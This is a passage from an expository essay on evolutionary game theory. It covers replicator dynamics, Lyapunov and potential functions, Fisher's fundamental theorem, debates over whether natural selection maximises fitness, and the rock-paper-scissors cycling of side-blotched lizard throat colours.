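Mean fitness is higher when members often meet a different type, because two rocks who meet get nothing, while a rock and a scissors get 2 and $-1$, a total of 1. Here rock is mainly replacing scissors, which makes the population more uniform for now. Paper is growing very fast relative to its numbers, but there is too little of it to offset this. But $\ln P$ depends on relative growth, so paper's rise affects it more than scissors' decline does.

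Mean fitness recovers to 1/3 at the centre, about twice its starting value. If we compared only the start and the end, we might conclude that selection had increased it throughout.

### A Lyapunov function for stable mixes

$\ln P$ is a special case of a much more general function. An evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) is a strategy or mix that no rare alternative can invade. Call the mix $\hat x$, and suppose that it is an interior ESS, meaning that it includes every type. We can measure how far the current population $x$ is from it with the relative entropy

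$$D(\hat x\,\|\,x) = \sum_i \hat x_i\ln\frac{\hat x_i}{x_i}$$

This is zero when the two mixes are the same and positive otherwise. It becomes infinite if the population loses one of the types in $\hat x$, which makes sense because the replicator equation cannot bring that type back.

Baez and Pollard (2015), in *Relative Entropy in Biological Systems*, work out how it changes. Only the shares $x_i$ depend on time, and $\ln x_i$ changes at the rate $f_i - \bar f$, as before. Since the shares in $\hat x$ sum to one, this gives

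$$\frac{dD}{dt} = \bar f - \sum_i\hat x_if_i$$

The sum on the right is the average fitness that a small group with the mix $\hat x$ would have in the current population. Relative entropy therefore falls whenever such a group would have a higher average fitness than that population.

Hofbauer and Sigmund show that an ESS has exactly this property:

$$\sum_i\hat x_if_i > \bar f \qquad\text{for every mix } x \text{ close to } \hat x \text{ but different from it}$$

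If the ESS is interior and fitness comes from pairwise meetings, the inequality holds for all other mixes, not just nearby ones. So $-D$ is a strict Lyapunov function, and a population with all its types present always converges to $\hat x$. Harper also gives the converse, that an interior mix is an ESS if relative entropy to it falls steadily from all nearby mixes.

In rock-paper-scissors with $w = 2$ and $l = 1$, the centre is an ESS, and

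$$D = -\ln 3 - \tfrac13\ln P$$

so a rise in $\ln P$ is the same thing as a fall in relative entropy. At the shares in the table, an evenly mixed group would have an average fitness of 1/3 while the population averages 0.164. Relative entropy is therefore falling at the difference, about 0.17, which is a third of the rate at which $\ln P$ is rising.

Baez and Pollard discuss a competing definition of evolutionary stability that replaces "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". Under this weaker definition, relative entropy never increases but may stay constant. When $w = l$, an evenly mixed group always does exactly as well as everyone else, so the centre would count as stable even though the population circles it forever.

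They also suggest reading relative entropy as the information the population has "left to learn". This neatly describes the first case of rock-paper-scissors, but we can only write the function down once we know $\hat x$. In that respect it resembles the functions that Gyllenberg and colleagues warned about, which peak at the right place because somebody constructed them to. It is somewhat more informative than those, because the result also shows that the population gets closer to $\hat x$ at every moment, which we couldn't have known from the end point alone.

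Populations can settle down without an ESS. Suppose that when paper beats rock or scissors beats paper, the winner gains 4 and the loser loses 1, but when rock beats scissors, the winner gains 1 and the loser loses 2. Hofbauer and Sigmund report a result by Christopher Zeeman which implies that all paths with the three types present end at one interior mix if the product of the wins exceeds the product of the losses. Here the products are 16 and 2, so all these paths end there. But the mix isn't an ESS, because the combined payoff when rock meets scissors is negative, and from some states relative entropy to the mix rises before it falls. Surace and colleagues cite a theorem that every stable end state has a smooth Lyapunov function, so a different one must exist here, but the theorem doesn't specify what it measures.

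With three types and pairwise payoffs, the replicator equation never produces a limit cycle, which is an isolated loop. The loops at $w = l$ are not isolated, because a population that starts near one follows a neighbouring loop. Griffin and Wu (2023), in *Higher Order Dynamics in the Replicator Equation Produce a Limit Cycle*, added payoffs for meetings of three members at once, so that, for instance, a rock that meets two scissors can win twice as much. In simulations they found an unstable limit cycle. Populations that start inside it spiral in to the centre, and those that start outside drift to the edges.

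No quantity can rise all the way round an isolated loop like this and, unlike the circles at $w = l$, the loop has no useful constant of motion near it. The paths that wind away from the loop start out arbitrarily close to it, so a continuous function that was constant along each path would have the same value everywhere nearby. The most we can have is a function that is constant on the loop and rises elsewhere, and Conley's theorem provides one for a very wide range of processes.

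### One variable, and steps that are too long

None of these complications arise if the state is a single number on a line. Suppose $\dot x = F(x)$ with $F$ continuous, and let

$$V(x) = \int_{x_0}^{x}F(u)\,du$$

where $x_0$ is any starting point we like. The slope of $V$ is $F$, so $V$ is a potential, and it rises at the rate $F(x)^2$. Every process of this kind has one. It can't cycle, because to get back to where it was it would have to pass through some point in both directions, and there is only one arrow at each point. A clock hand does go round with only one variable, but its positions form a circle and not a line.

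A population with two types has only one variable, since the second share is one minus the first. Traulsen and Hauert (2009), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, list four possible outcomes with pairwise payoffs: one type always takes over, whichever type starts above some threshold takes over, the two settle into a stable mixture, or nothing changes. The replicator equation can cycle only with three or more types.

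The potential may not be anything we'd think of as a goal. In the hawk-dove game, two animals compete for a prize. Hawks fight for it, while doves give way to hawks and share with each other on average. Suppose the prize is worth 2 and losing a fight costs 4. If $x$ is the share of hawks, their advantage over doves is $1 - 2x$, and with the Shahshahani metric the potential is

$$V = x - x^2$$

Selection takes the population to half hawks and half doves, where the potential $V$ is highest. Mean fitness is $1 - 2x^2$, so if hawks start out rare, it falls from nearly 1 to 0.5 as $V$ rises.

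All of this assumes that the process moves continuously. Generations and training steps are discrete, and a long enough step can jump over the top of a hill or the bottom of a valley. Take the function $x^2/2$, whose slope at $x$ is $x$, and go downhill with step size $\eta$:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x - \eta x = (1 - \eta)\,x$$

With $\eta = 0.5$ the distance from the bottom halves each time. With $\eta = 1.5$ every step lands on the other side of the valley, but the distance still halves. With $\eta = 2$ and a start at 1, the process goes

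$$1,\ -1,\ 1,\ -1,\ \dots$$

and never gets any lower. With anything above 2 it climbs out of the valley. The definitions carry over to steps if we compare $V$ before and after each one, as McLachlan and colleagues do. The same function then falls at every step if $\eta$ is between 0 and 2, is a constant of motion at exactly 2 and rises at every step beyond that. The arrows come from a potential throughout.

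*The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009) gives relative entropy a similar role when a population changes in steps, but the length of the steps also matters. In rock-paper-scissors with $w = 2$ and $l = 1$, suppose the population follows its arrow in a straight line for a fixed time before switching to the arrow at its new position. Near the centre, it still spirals in if that time is less than 3/7 of a unit. If the time is longer, each step overshoots the curve by so much that the population spirals out. When $w = l$, steps of any length turn the closed loops into outward spirals.

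## When natural selection climbs something

In 1932 the geneticist Sewall Wright pictured a population as a point on what biologists call an adaptive landscape, where height is mean fitness. Selection pushes the population uphill until it reaches a peak, which may be lower than other peaks. This picture is exactly right for one simple kind of population, and it fails in a different way for each of the simplifying assumptions we drop.

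### One gene with constant fitnesses

Most animals carry two copies of each gene, one from each parent. Suppose a gene comes in two versions, or alleles, A and a, and that A makes up a share $p$ of all the copies in the population. If mating is random, the genotypes AA, Aa and aa have shares of $p^2$, $2p(1-p)$ and $(1-p)^2$. Suppose also that selection acts only through survival and that each genotype's chance of surviving never changes. Bourrat (2020), in *Adaptation, Local Frequency-Dependent and Global Frequency-Independent Selection*, derives the change in $p$ over one generation, a result called Wright's formula:

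$$\Delta p = \frac{p(1-p)}{2\bar w}\,\frac{d\bar w}{dp}$$

Here $\bar w$ is mean fitness. The fraction in front is positive as long as both alleles are present, so $p$ always moves in the direction that increases $\bar w$.

The sickle-cell allele is a well-known case. People with one copy have some protection against malaria, while people with two copies have severe anaemia. Let a be the sickle-cell allele, and take made-up fitnesses of 0.8 for AA, 1 for Aa and 0.2 for aa. Then

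$$\bar w = 1 - 0.2p^2 - 0.8(1-p)^2$$

If half the copies are A, mean fitness is 0.75 and the slope is 0.6, so the formula gives $\Delta p = (0.25/1.5)\times 0.6 = 0.1$. Repeating the calculation gives:

| Generation | Share of A | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.750 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.820 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.830 |
| Eventually | 0.80 | 0.840 |

A population that starts with 95% A has an initial mean fitness of about 0.818 and climbs the same peak from the other side. It therefore shows both persistence and plasticity.

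John Kingman proved in 1961 that mean fitness never falls in this model, however many alleles the gene has. We can see why there is a potential by treating the alleles as players in a game. When A and a meet in one body, they survive or die together, so they get the same payoff. This makes the game a partnership game, whose potential is half the mean fitness.

The geneticist Motoo Kimura went further, claiming that selection raises mean fitness as fast as possible. With two alleles, this adds nothing to the claim that mean fitness rises, because there are only two directions to move in. Bratus, Novozhilov and Semenov (2017) point out in *Adaptive Fitness Landscape for Replicator Systems* that with three or more alleles, Kimura's claim is a theorem only if we measure distance with the Shahshahani metric. Yuri Svirezhev and Siavash Shahshahani worked out this geometry in the 1970s.

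### Two genes can pull the population downhill

Sexual reproduction gives offspring a new combination of genes, so a gene that worked well with a parent's other genes may work badly with the offspring's.

A small example shows how much this matters. Take an organism that carries one copy of each gene, as many fungi do, and follow two of its genes. The combinations AB and ab work well and have a fitness of 1, while Ab and aB have a fitness of 0.5. Suppose half the population is AB and half is ab, so mean fitness is 1. If members mate at random and the two genes shuffle freely, a quarter of the offspring get a bad combination, and mean fitness drops to 0.875. Selection removes some of these, but the next round of mating produces more. Mean fitness falls to 0.839 and then towards 0.82, where selection and shuffling balance. (The balance is delicate. If AB starts out slightly more common, it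 eventually takes over and mean fitness climbs back to 1.)

The Australian statistician Patrick Moran published the classic results of this kind in 1964, for organisms with two copies of each gene. Deakin (1973), in *The Effect of Epistasis in the Standard Two-Locus Model*, lists three of them:

- The shares of the alleles don't determine mean fitness.
- A population can come to rest where mean fitness isn't at a peak, or even on level ground.
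- Mean fitness can fall from one generation to the next.

The fungus has all three features. For instance, A and B each keep a share of one half throughout, while mean fitness falls from 1 to 0.82.

In some populations, no function of the state rises at every step under selection and recombination together. These populations cycle, and any such function would have to come back down when the population returned to an earlier state. Akin (1982), in *Cycling in Simple Genetic Systems*, found stable limit cycles in a model with two genes, two alleles of each and constant fitnesses. Alan Hastings had reported cycling in such models a year earlier. A defender of the landscape could still reply that selection pushes the population uphill while recombination pulls it down.

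How often populations cycle depends partly on the strength of selection. Russell, Russell and colleagues (2019), in *Stable cycling in quasi-linkage equilibrium*, explain why weak selection usually prevents cycling. Recombination quickly brings the associations between genes close to a steady level. Allele frequencies then change slowly along a surface on which the population behaves much as if it were following a gradient. Every weakly selected population comes to rest if mild technical conditions hold.

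But Russell and colleagues also describe a model in which the population reaches such a surface and still cycles. One of the model's two genes makes a protein that cuts matching DNA at the other, and the cell repairs the cut by copying from the partner chromosome. With one set of parameters, a population that starts with allele shares of 25% and 75% settles down, but one that starts at 5% and 95% approaches a cycle in which alleles alternate between near extinction and near fixation. When they replaced separate generations with continuous time, the cycle always became unstable, and they found a Lyapunov function showing that populations starting in one region of the state space approach a resting point.

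### The prisoner's dilemma

Under frequency-dependent selection, mean fitness can fall without any shuffling of genes, as it did in the hawk-dove game. The prisoner's dilemma is a starker case, because selection can take a population of cooperators and defectors from nearly the highest possible mean fitness to the lowest. Two cooperators who meet get 3 each, and two defectors get 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing.

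Let $x$ be the share of cooperators, and suppose members meet at random and breed true. Then

$$f_C = 3x, \qquad f_D = 5x + (1-x) = 1 + 4x$$

Cooperators are always less fit, by $1 + x$, so the replicator equation gives

$$\dot x = -x(1-x)(1+x)$$

and the population ends up with only defectors, unless it had none to begin with. With the Shahshahani metric, the potential is the function whose slope is the cooperators' fitness minus the defectors':

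$$V = -\tfrac12x^2 - x$$

Mean fitness is $1 + 3x - x^2$. The two move in opposite directions all the way:

| Share of cooperators | Potential $V$ | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.50 | 3.00 |
| 0.9 | −1.31 | 2.89 |
| 0.5 | −0.63 | 2.25 |
| 0.1 | −0.11 | 1.29 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

This population climbs $V$ by the steepest route. $V$ adds up the advantage that defectors have at each mix the population passes through, and nobody would call that sum fitness or the good of the species. We can't dismiss the climb as an artefact of a strange metric, because the same metric makes mean fitness the potential in the one-gene case.

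Now suppose that everyone who meets a defector gets 3 extra. This kind of bonus leaves all the arrows unchanged, so $V$ is the same function as before and the population again goes from cooperators to defectors at the same speed. But mean fitness is now $4 - x^2$, which rises from 3 to 4. Two populations can therefore pass through the same mixes at the same times while mean fitness falls in one and rises in the other. If the goal of selection has to show in what the population does, then raising mean fitness is the goal in both populations or in neither.

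Bratus and colleagues give another example, the hypercycle, in which each of three types helps the next one to multiply. With helping rates of 0.25, 0.3 and 0.35, mean fitness peaks at about 0.101, but the population settles at a different mix of types, where mean fitness is about 0.098. A population that starts at the peak therefore declines in mean fitness. The hypercycle still has a strict Lyapunov function.

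Letting the payoffs themselves evolve can give selection a peak to climb again. *Mathematical Model of Evolution of Non-Degenerate Replicator Systems* (2026) does this for hypercycles and several other systems, with payoffs that change much more slowly than the shares of the types. Mean fitness then rises in every system, which is expected because the model treats the slow change as a search for the payoffs with the highest mean fitness at equilibrium. The evolved systems also resist parasites, which is more surprising.

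### Fisher's fundamental theorem

In 1930, the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. In his wording, the rate of increase in fitness equals the genetic variance in fitness, where variance is the average squared distance from the mean. He compared it to the second law of thermodynamics, according to which the entropy of an isolated system never decreases.

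For types that breed true and have fixed fitnesses, the theorem is straightforward. In the earlier population with shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and fitnesses of 1, 2 and 3, the variance is

$$0.5(0.7)^2 + 0.3(0.3)^2 + 0.2(1.3)^2 = 0.61$$

and mean fitness is indeed rising at a rate of 0.61.

Wright and most other biologists took the theorem to be about the total change in mean fitness, which would mean that mean fitness never falls, since a variance is never negative. Read this way, the theorem is false in general, as the prisoner's dilemma shows. Fisher had built an example in which mean fitness falls, and in 1941 he objected that he had never written about how mean fitness evolves. *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem* (2011) argues that the two men talked past each other, because Wright wanted to know where populations go in the long run and Fisher was stating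 a general law.

In 1972 George Price proposed the reading that most specialists now accept, on which the theorem describes only part of the change. It relies on what Fisher called the average effect of an allele. We give each allele a number, so that adding the numbers for an individual's two alleles predicts its fitness as accurately as possible. If $\beta_i$ is the average effect of allele $i$ and $p_i$ its share, mean fitness is $2\sum_i p_i\beta_i$. With primes for the next generation, the change in mean fitness splits exactly in two:

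$$\Delta\bar w = 2\sum_i \beta_i\,\Delta p_i \;+\; 2\sum_i p_i'\,\Delta\beta_i$$

The first sum is what the change would have been if the average effects had stayed the same. Fisher's theorem is about only this sum, which equals the additive genetic variance (the variance in the predicted fitnesses) divided by mean fitness.

In the sickle-cell example, with A at 50%, the average effects are 0.525 for A and 0.225 for a. The first sum is therefore $2(0.525 - 0.225)\times 0.1 = 0.06$. Dividing the additive variance, 0.045, by the mean fitness, 0.75, also gives 0.06. But mean fitness rises by only 0.05, from 0.75 to 0.80. As A becomes more common, more of its copies are in AA individuals, who lack protection against malaria, so A's average effect falls to 0.48 while a's rises to 0.28. These changes account for the 0.01 difference.

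We can split the change in the prisoner's dilemma in the same way, with the fitnesses of the two types in place of average effects. When half the population cooperates, the rates are:

- from the change in shares, with fitnesses held fixed: +0.56
- from the change in fitnesses: −1.31
- in total: −0.75

The leftover part matters much more in the prisoner's dilemma than in the sickle-cell example. In the sickle-cell example, it depends on the square of the change in $p$. If selection moved $p$ a tenth as far on the same landscape, Fisher's part would be a tenth as large and the leftover a hundredth as large. In the prisoner's dilemma, both parts shrink in proportion, so the leftover outweighs Fisher's part over any interval, however short.

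Biologists disagree about whether Fisher's part should be called the change "due to natural selection". Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, argues that it shouldn't, because selection is also partly responsible for the leftover. Selection changes the alleles' shares, which in turn affect their average effects. Okasha developed one suggested repair from Price's work. Under this repair, the theorem gives the change due to selection in a constant environment, where an allele's environment includes its companions. Birch replies that this makes the claim empty in the disputed cases, because selection can't act there without changing that environment.

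The Oxford biologist Alan Grafen defends Fisher in *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection* (2020), pointing out that Fisher gave his own equation for the total change ten pages after the theorem. It subtracts one term for the deterioration of the environment and another for crowding. Anyone who wants to say that selection improves organisms needs a way to separate selection's contribution from everything else, and Grafen complains that the critics haven't offered one. But his own model of the total change suggests that Fisher's separation was slightly wrong. When selection favours a middle value of a trait, it also raises mean fitness by narrowing the spread of that trait in the population, which the theorem leaves out.

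Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, compares Fisher's method to isolating gravity from friction when explaining how a body moves, and to training neural networks by gradient descent, which works out the effect of changing each weight while holding the others fixed. This is a good analogy for how to assign credit, but it doesn't help determine whether the total rises. With a fixed loss, the individual effects add up to the total change if the steps are small enough, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma they don't, however small the steps are.

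Rock-paper-scissors shows most clearly why Fisher's part can't supply a rising quantity that depends only on the population's state. When a win adds as much fitness as a loss subtracts, mean fitness is zero at every mix of types. The population moves in a closed loop, and Fisher's part is positive all the way round because the types always differ in fitness. Adding it up over one loop gives a positive total, but a quantity that depended only on the population's state would have returned to its starting value.

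The variance in fitness measures speed. Under the Shahshahani metric, it equals the squared length of the replicator arrow, $\sum_i x_i(f_i - \bar f)^2$. *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (Baez, 2021) proves a version of the theorem along these lines for fitnesses that are any continuous functions of the populations. Harper gives another general version, in which the variance is the rate at which the potential rises, if a potential exists. In the prisoner's dilemma, $V$ rises at 0.56 when half the population cooperates, as Harper's version requires.

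### Four things "maximising fitness" could mean

Ecologists regularly assume that selection maximises fitness, but most population geneticists doubt that anyone can justify the assumption. Birch thinks part of the problem is that the claim has at least four meanings. It can refer to the population's mean fitness or to each organism's own fitness, and it can describe either where a population stops changing or the direction in which it changes.

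| | Where the population stops | Which way it moves |
|---|---|---|
| **Mean fitness** | MAX-A: an equilibrium is stable if and only if mean fitness is at a maximum | MAX-B: away from equilibrium, selection reliably pushes mean fitness up |
| **Individual fitness** | MAX-C: an equilibrium is stable if and only if every organism has the fittest phenotype feasible for it | MAX-D: away from equilibrium, selection reliably pushes the population towards such a point |

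(A phenotype is an organism's actual traits, including its behaviour, as opposed to its genes.)

The hypercycle is a counterexample to MAX-A, and the prisoner's dilemma to MAX-B. Defection does fit MAX-C, since no member of a population of defectors could do better by cooperating. This is why MAX-C appeals to people who study social behaviour. But the sickle-cell example contradicts MAX-C, because at the peak only 32% of the population are Aa and everybody else has a less fit phenotype. The sickle-cell example is also a problem for MAX-D, as is rock-paper-scissors, where each type outcompetes the last without bringing the population closer to an optimum.

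Peter Hammerstein, a theoretical biologist, tried to save something like MAX-C with what he called the streetcar theory. In this theory, a population may make several temporary stops because of its genetics, but mutations eventually get it moving again. For example, a new allele might protect against malaria without causing anaemia, and then everybody could have the best phenotype. Birch accepts the reasoning but notes that it depends on the right mutations turning up before the environment changes, which theory can't guarantee.

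### Grafen's Formal Darwinism

Grafen's Formal Darwinism project tries to justify treating organisms as if they were trying to maximise their fitness. One half of it is the Price equation, which describes how the average of any inherited quantity changes between generations. The other half comes from economics and states what it means for an organism to choose the best phenotype from a set of options. Two definitions connect them. There is "scope for selection" if the average of some inherited quantity, real or hypothetical, should change in the next generation. There is "potential for positive selection" if selection would favour some feasible phenotype were it present. Grafen proves four links:

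1. If every organism is optimal, there is neither scope nor potential.
2. If all are suboptimal to the same degree, there is potential but no scope.
3. If organisms differ in how well they do, there is scope, and each gene's share changes by its covariance with fitness.
4. If there is neither scope nor potential, every organism is optimal.

The proofs assume fair inheritance and no mutation. The original version also excluded social interaction, but Grafen later extended it to social behaviour using inclusive fitness, which takes account of an organism's effects on its relatives. Frequency-dependent selection is still largely outside the project.

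Birch doesn't dispute the links but denies that they establish MAX-C or MAX-D. His main example, which Grafen had discussed, is a population made up entirely of the fittest genotype, in a case where that genotype has two different alleles. With the sickle-cell numbers, everyone is Aa, mean fitness is 1, and there is neither scope nor potential for selection. After one round of random mating, a quarter of the population is AA and a quarter is aa, and mean fitness is 0.75. It then climbs to 0.84 and never gets back to 1. So a population can have neither scope nor potential for selection and still be unstable. The links also don't imply that a population will converge on anything, because they hold equally well in one that cycles.

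Grafen, a supporter of the project, has written that if the links between selection and apparent design are too weak, then Darwin was wrong. *The purpose of adaptation* treats Fisher's theorem as the formal basis for saying that organisms seem to have the purpose of maximising their fitness, even if they don't fully achieve it. This claim is about organisms and doesn't attribute a purpose to natural selection itself.

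Birch suggests looking for conditional principles instead of a universal one. If selection maximises fitness only in special circumstances, then a trait that is close to the best available probably evolved in those circumstances. Biologists can test that against what they know about the species' mating system and genetics. This seems a sensible response to Grafen's worry, because explaining how eyes evolved doesn't require a theorem that covers every population.

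Bourrat is more ambitious. He accepts that selection within a local population often depends on how common each type is, but argues that these effects even out across a very large number of local populations over a much longer time. At that scale each type has a nearly constant fitness, so mean fitness rises after all. But if a type spreads through most of the local populations, the conditions its members meet there will presumably change too. It seems biologists would also have to check case by case whether the effects even out.

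### Likening selection to choice

According to Wilson's review of Okasha's book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Okasha thinks the language of agents tends to cause confusion when biologists apply it to selection itself and not just to organisms. In his chapter *Wright’s Adaptive Landscape, Fisher’s Fundamental Theorem*, he argues that selection climbs the landscape only under particular conditions, and even then doesn't usually take the steepest route. He therefore concludes that likening natural selection to goal-directed choice is misleading.

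The point about steepness is fairly weak, because whether a route is the steepest depends on the metric, and a torpedo that weaves towards a ship still has the ship as its target. The restricted conditions are a better reason, because they mean that someone who expects selection to behave like an agent trying to raise mean fitness will often predict the wrong outcome.

But this only counts against mean fitness as the goal. In the prisoner's dilemma, selection always raises $V$, and by the steepest route, so it passes both of Okasha's tests if we use $V$ instead of mean fitness. To deny that raising $V$ is a goal, we need a further requirement, perhaps that a goal must be something an agent could have a reason to want. Someone choosing for the whole population would keep the cooperators, while someone choosing only for themselves would defect. Defecting matches the direction of selection here,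 but then the goal belongs to the individual player and not to the process.

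## Side-blotched lizards and other populations that cycle

The prisoner's dilemma has a potential because it has only two types. Rock-paper-scissors has three types and no potential, but its neat payoffs came from a textbook example. The best evidence that something similar happens in nature comes from the side-blotched lizard, a small reptile of western North America. The biologist Barry Sinervo began following a population near Los Banos, California, around 1990. Most of these lizards live only about a year, so the yearly counts roughly track generations.

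### Three kinds of male

In the breeding season, each male has an orange, blue or yellow throat. The New York Times (2026) describes orange males as fighters that hold large territories with as many as six females. They often take females from blue males, which guard one or two females on a small territory and help other blue males against orange ones. Yellow males hold no territory, but mimic females and mate secretly on other males' territories.

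An orange male can't watch six females over a wide area, so yellow males father many of the young there. A blue male stays close to his one or two females and usually chases yellow males off. Orange beats blue, blue beats yellow and yellow beats orange. Sinervo saw orange males predominate for a year or two, followed by yellow, then blue, then orange again.

Sinervo and Lively (1996) modelled this in *The rock–paper–scissors game and the evolution of alternative male strategies*, using payoffs estimated from field data on the males' territories. In the model, each type could invade one of the others when it was rare, but another type could invade it when it was common. The model predicted that the three types' shares of the population would oscillate, which matched six years of counts.

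A six-year record covers little more than one cycle of four or five years, which isn't enough to tell whether the cycle repeats forever or is dying away. Longer records suggest that it would die away without disturbances from the weather, although the website of Sinervo's lab at UC Santa Cruz describes the males as locked in an ecological "perpetual motion machine".

### Estimating payoffs from yearly counts

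Friedman, Magnani and colleagues (2017), in *Evolutionary games, climate and the generation of diversity*, had about 25 years of counts from the original population. Sinervo was one of the authors, and his group had also run an experiment. In 1999 they released young lizards from laboratory crosses on three other rock outcrops, choosing the parents so that a different colour would be most common on each. These were the intended starting mixes, which the team predicted from the parents:

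| Outcrop | Orange | Blue | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange World | 52% | 16% | 32% |
| Blue World | 17% | 44% | 39% |
| Yellow World | 26% | 18% | 56% |

The team then followed all four populations for 14 years. To get payoffs from the counts, they used the version of the replicator equation for separate generations:

$$x_i(\text{next year}) = x_i\,\frac{f_i}{\bar f}, \qquad f_i = \sum_j a_{ij}x_j$$

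A type that is 10% fitter than average has a 10% larger share the next year. Given nine payoffs $a_{ij}$ and this year's mix, the equation predicts next year's mix. A real population will differ from the prediction, partly because it contains a limited number of males, so Friedman and colleagues treated each observed mix as a random draw centred on the predicted one. They then used a computer to search for the payoffs that made the whole sequence of counts most probable.

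The scatter was large. In the simplest version of the model, it was about what one would expect if only 22 males had founded each generation. For a type with a predicted share of 40%, that means a typical miss of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4\times 0.6}{21.7+1}} \approx 0.10$$

or ten percentage points. With this much noise, the exact payoffs matter less than their order, which came out as follows:

| When the other males are mostly | Does best | Comes second | Does worst |
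|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | Yellow | Blue | Orange |
| Blue | Orange | Yellow | Blue |
| Yellow | Blue | Orange | Yellow |

The winners are the same ones Sinervo and Lively found. Surprisingly, the last column shows that every type does worst against itself. Earlier estimates, which counted only how many young a male sired, placed each type second against itself. The new method counts sons that survive to adulthood. Friedman and colleagues suggest that sons of the common type may survive less well, or that females may prefer males of a rare type.

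### No potential, but probably a rising quantity

The table is enough to settle whether this three-type game has a potential, even without the payoffs themselves. With o, b and y for the three colours, and the payoff to the first-named type when it meets the second, the test for three types requires

$$a_{ob} + a_{by} + a_{yo} = a_{bo} + a_{yb} + a_{oy}$$

The left-hand side contains the best payoff against each of blue, yellow and orange, and the right-hand side contains the second-best against each. The left-hand side is therefore always larger, so the test fails whatever the exact values are. It also fails for the earlier estimates, because the right-hand side then contains the three worst payoffs.

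The missing potential doesn't mean that the population would cycle forever. Suppose the best payoff is 2, the second-best is 1 and the worst is 0. These numbers are made up, but they are in the right order. A population that starts with 80% orange males then changes like this:

| Year | Orange | Blue | Yellow | Product of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.0080 |
| 1 | 47% | 20% | 33% | 0.0308 |
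| 2 | 36% | 24% | 40% | 0.0344 |
| 3 | 32% | 28% | 39% | 0.0360 |
| 4 | 31% | 32% | 37% | 0.0367 |
| 5 | 32% | 33% | 35% | 0.0369 |

Orange declines as yellow spreads, and yellow then begins to decline as blue spreads, but by then the three are almost equally common. Near the centre, a full cycle takes about 12 years and shrinks the population's distance from the centre by a factor of more than 700. The product of the shares, which also rose in one version of rock-paper-scissors, increases every year towards its maximum of 0.0370.

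The payoffs that Friedman and colleagues estimated lead to a less even resting point, with 38% orange, 40% blue and 22% yellow. They calculate that if conditions stayed average, a population with at least 10% of each colour would come within sampling error of that point in five to eight years at most.

The order of the payoffs also explains why no colour should die out. Suppose a population contains only orange and blue males and has settled at a mix where the two are equally fit. A yellow male does better than a blue one against both orange and blue, so he is fitter than the blue males and therefore fitter than the orange males too. By the same reasoning, orange can invade a mix of blue and yellow, and blue can invade a mix of orange and yellow. Since limit cycles are impossible here in continuous time, a population that can't lose a type has to settle at a mix of all three.

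Friedman and colleagues go further and call the resting point an ESS, in which case relative entropy to it would be a Lyapunov function. The order of the payoffs doesn't guarantee an ESS, but a stable mix that isn't an ESS still has some Lyapunov function, as in Zeeman's game. Friedman and colleagues say that even the earlier payoffs implied a slow inward spiral with a little noise.

This makes the lizards a weaker example than they seem in arguments about evolution and AI. The four-line argument needs a process that returns to an earlier state when nothing disturbs it, and with either set of payoffs an undisturbed lizard population would stop cycling. Critics who call evolution non-conservative are still right that these payoffs don't come from a landscape, at least with the Shahshahani metric.

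### Weather keeps the population moving

Random disturbances may sustain the wild lizards' cycles, just as random nudges keep a pendulum with friction swinging. Friedman and colleagues looked for such disturbances in crowding and summer heat. They measured heat by the number of hours in which the air was above 37.4°C, the temperature the lizards prefer. Hatchlings weigh about half a gram and warm up quickly, so on hot days they have to retreat into the shade, which may hurt some colours more than others.

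The model fitted the counts significantly better when heat and crowding could change the payoffs. For example, yellow did better than usual against itself after hot summers. Friedman and colleagues recalculated the resting point for each year's conditions and found that it jumped around the triangle. In many years it lay on an edge, where one colour would eventually disappear if the same conditions continued. They describe the population as chasing "an erratic moving target". With payoffs that depend on heat and crowding, the model reproduces the observed oscillations of four to five years.

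A process can have a goal even if its target moves, as the example of the torpedo and the ship showed. The experiment resembles a test of plasticity, because the populations started from different mixes and were cycling roughly in step within ten generations. But their agreement is weak evidence of a shared goal, because all four outcrops had much the same weather, which would also bring four thermometers on one hillside into agreement.

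Cool climates seem to have ended the cycle in some places. Many northern populations have lost the yellow males, and some have only orange ones. Yellow males father most of their young late in the breeding season, which a cool climate cuts short. A population with two colours that breed true can be described by a single variable, the frequency of one colour, so it has a potential function again, although it belongs to the same species and follows much the same rules.

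### Two gene variants instead of three

All these models assumed that each colour had its own gene variant. Corl, Guzman and colleagues (2026), in *The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game*, tested that assumption and found that it was wrong. They compared the genomes of 44 orange and 45 blue males and found one region that clearly differed, next to a gene that helps to make both an orange pigment and several of the brain's chemical messengers. The region comes in two versions, O and B. They also checked which versions 20 yellow males carried, ten of which had a blue patch on the throat:

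| Throat colour | Two Bs | One of each | Two Os |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | 0 | 0 | 44 |
| Blue | 9 | 33 | 3 |
| Yellow with a blue patch | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| All yellow | 4 | 2 | 4 |

Every orange male had two copies of O, and nearly every blue male had at least one B. The three exceptions may be mistakes in the field notes, since every photographed blue male had a B. Most yellow males had a B as well. The four without one were unusually small, so their colour may have been a passing stage.

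No third version distinguished the yellow males, and a search through the rest of the genome found no other gene for yellow. The sample of yellow males was small, so the search could have missed a gene with a modest effect. But Corl and colleagues offer a plausible alternative, that a male with a B turns blue if he wins a territory and otherwise turns yellow and sneaks. Earlier fieldworkers had seen yellow males turn permanently blue late in the season, usually when a territory became free.

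The explanation also predicts that the shares of blue and yellow males should rise and fall together, because both colours come from the same genes. If each colour had its own variant instead, every pair of colours should be weakly negatively correlated. In an evenly spaced cycle in which three colours take equal turns at the top, each pair would have a correlation of −0.5. Corl and colleagues checked 14 years of field counts from data published by Friedman and colleagues. Their test results correspond to a correlation of about +0.57 between blue and yellow, and about −0.78 between blue and orange.

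So the population seems to swing mostly between orange and the other two colors. Yellow could still peak a little before blue, as in Sinervo's account, but the loop would be much flatter than in the rock-paper-scissors description.

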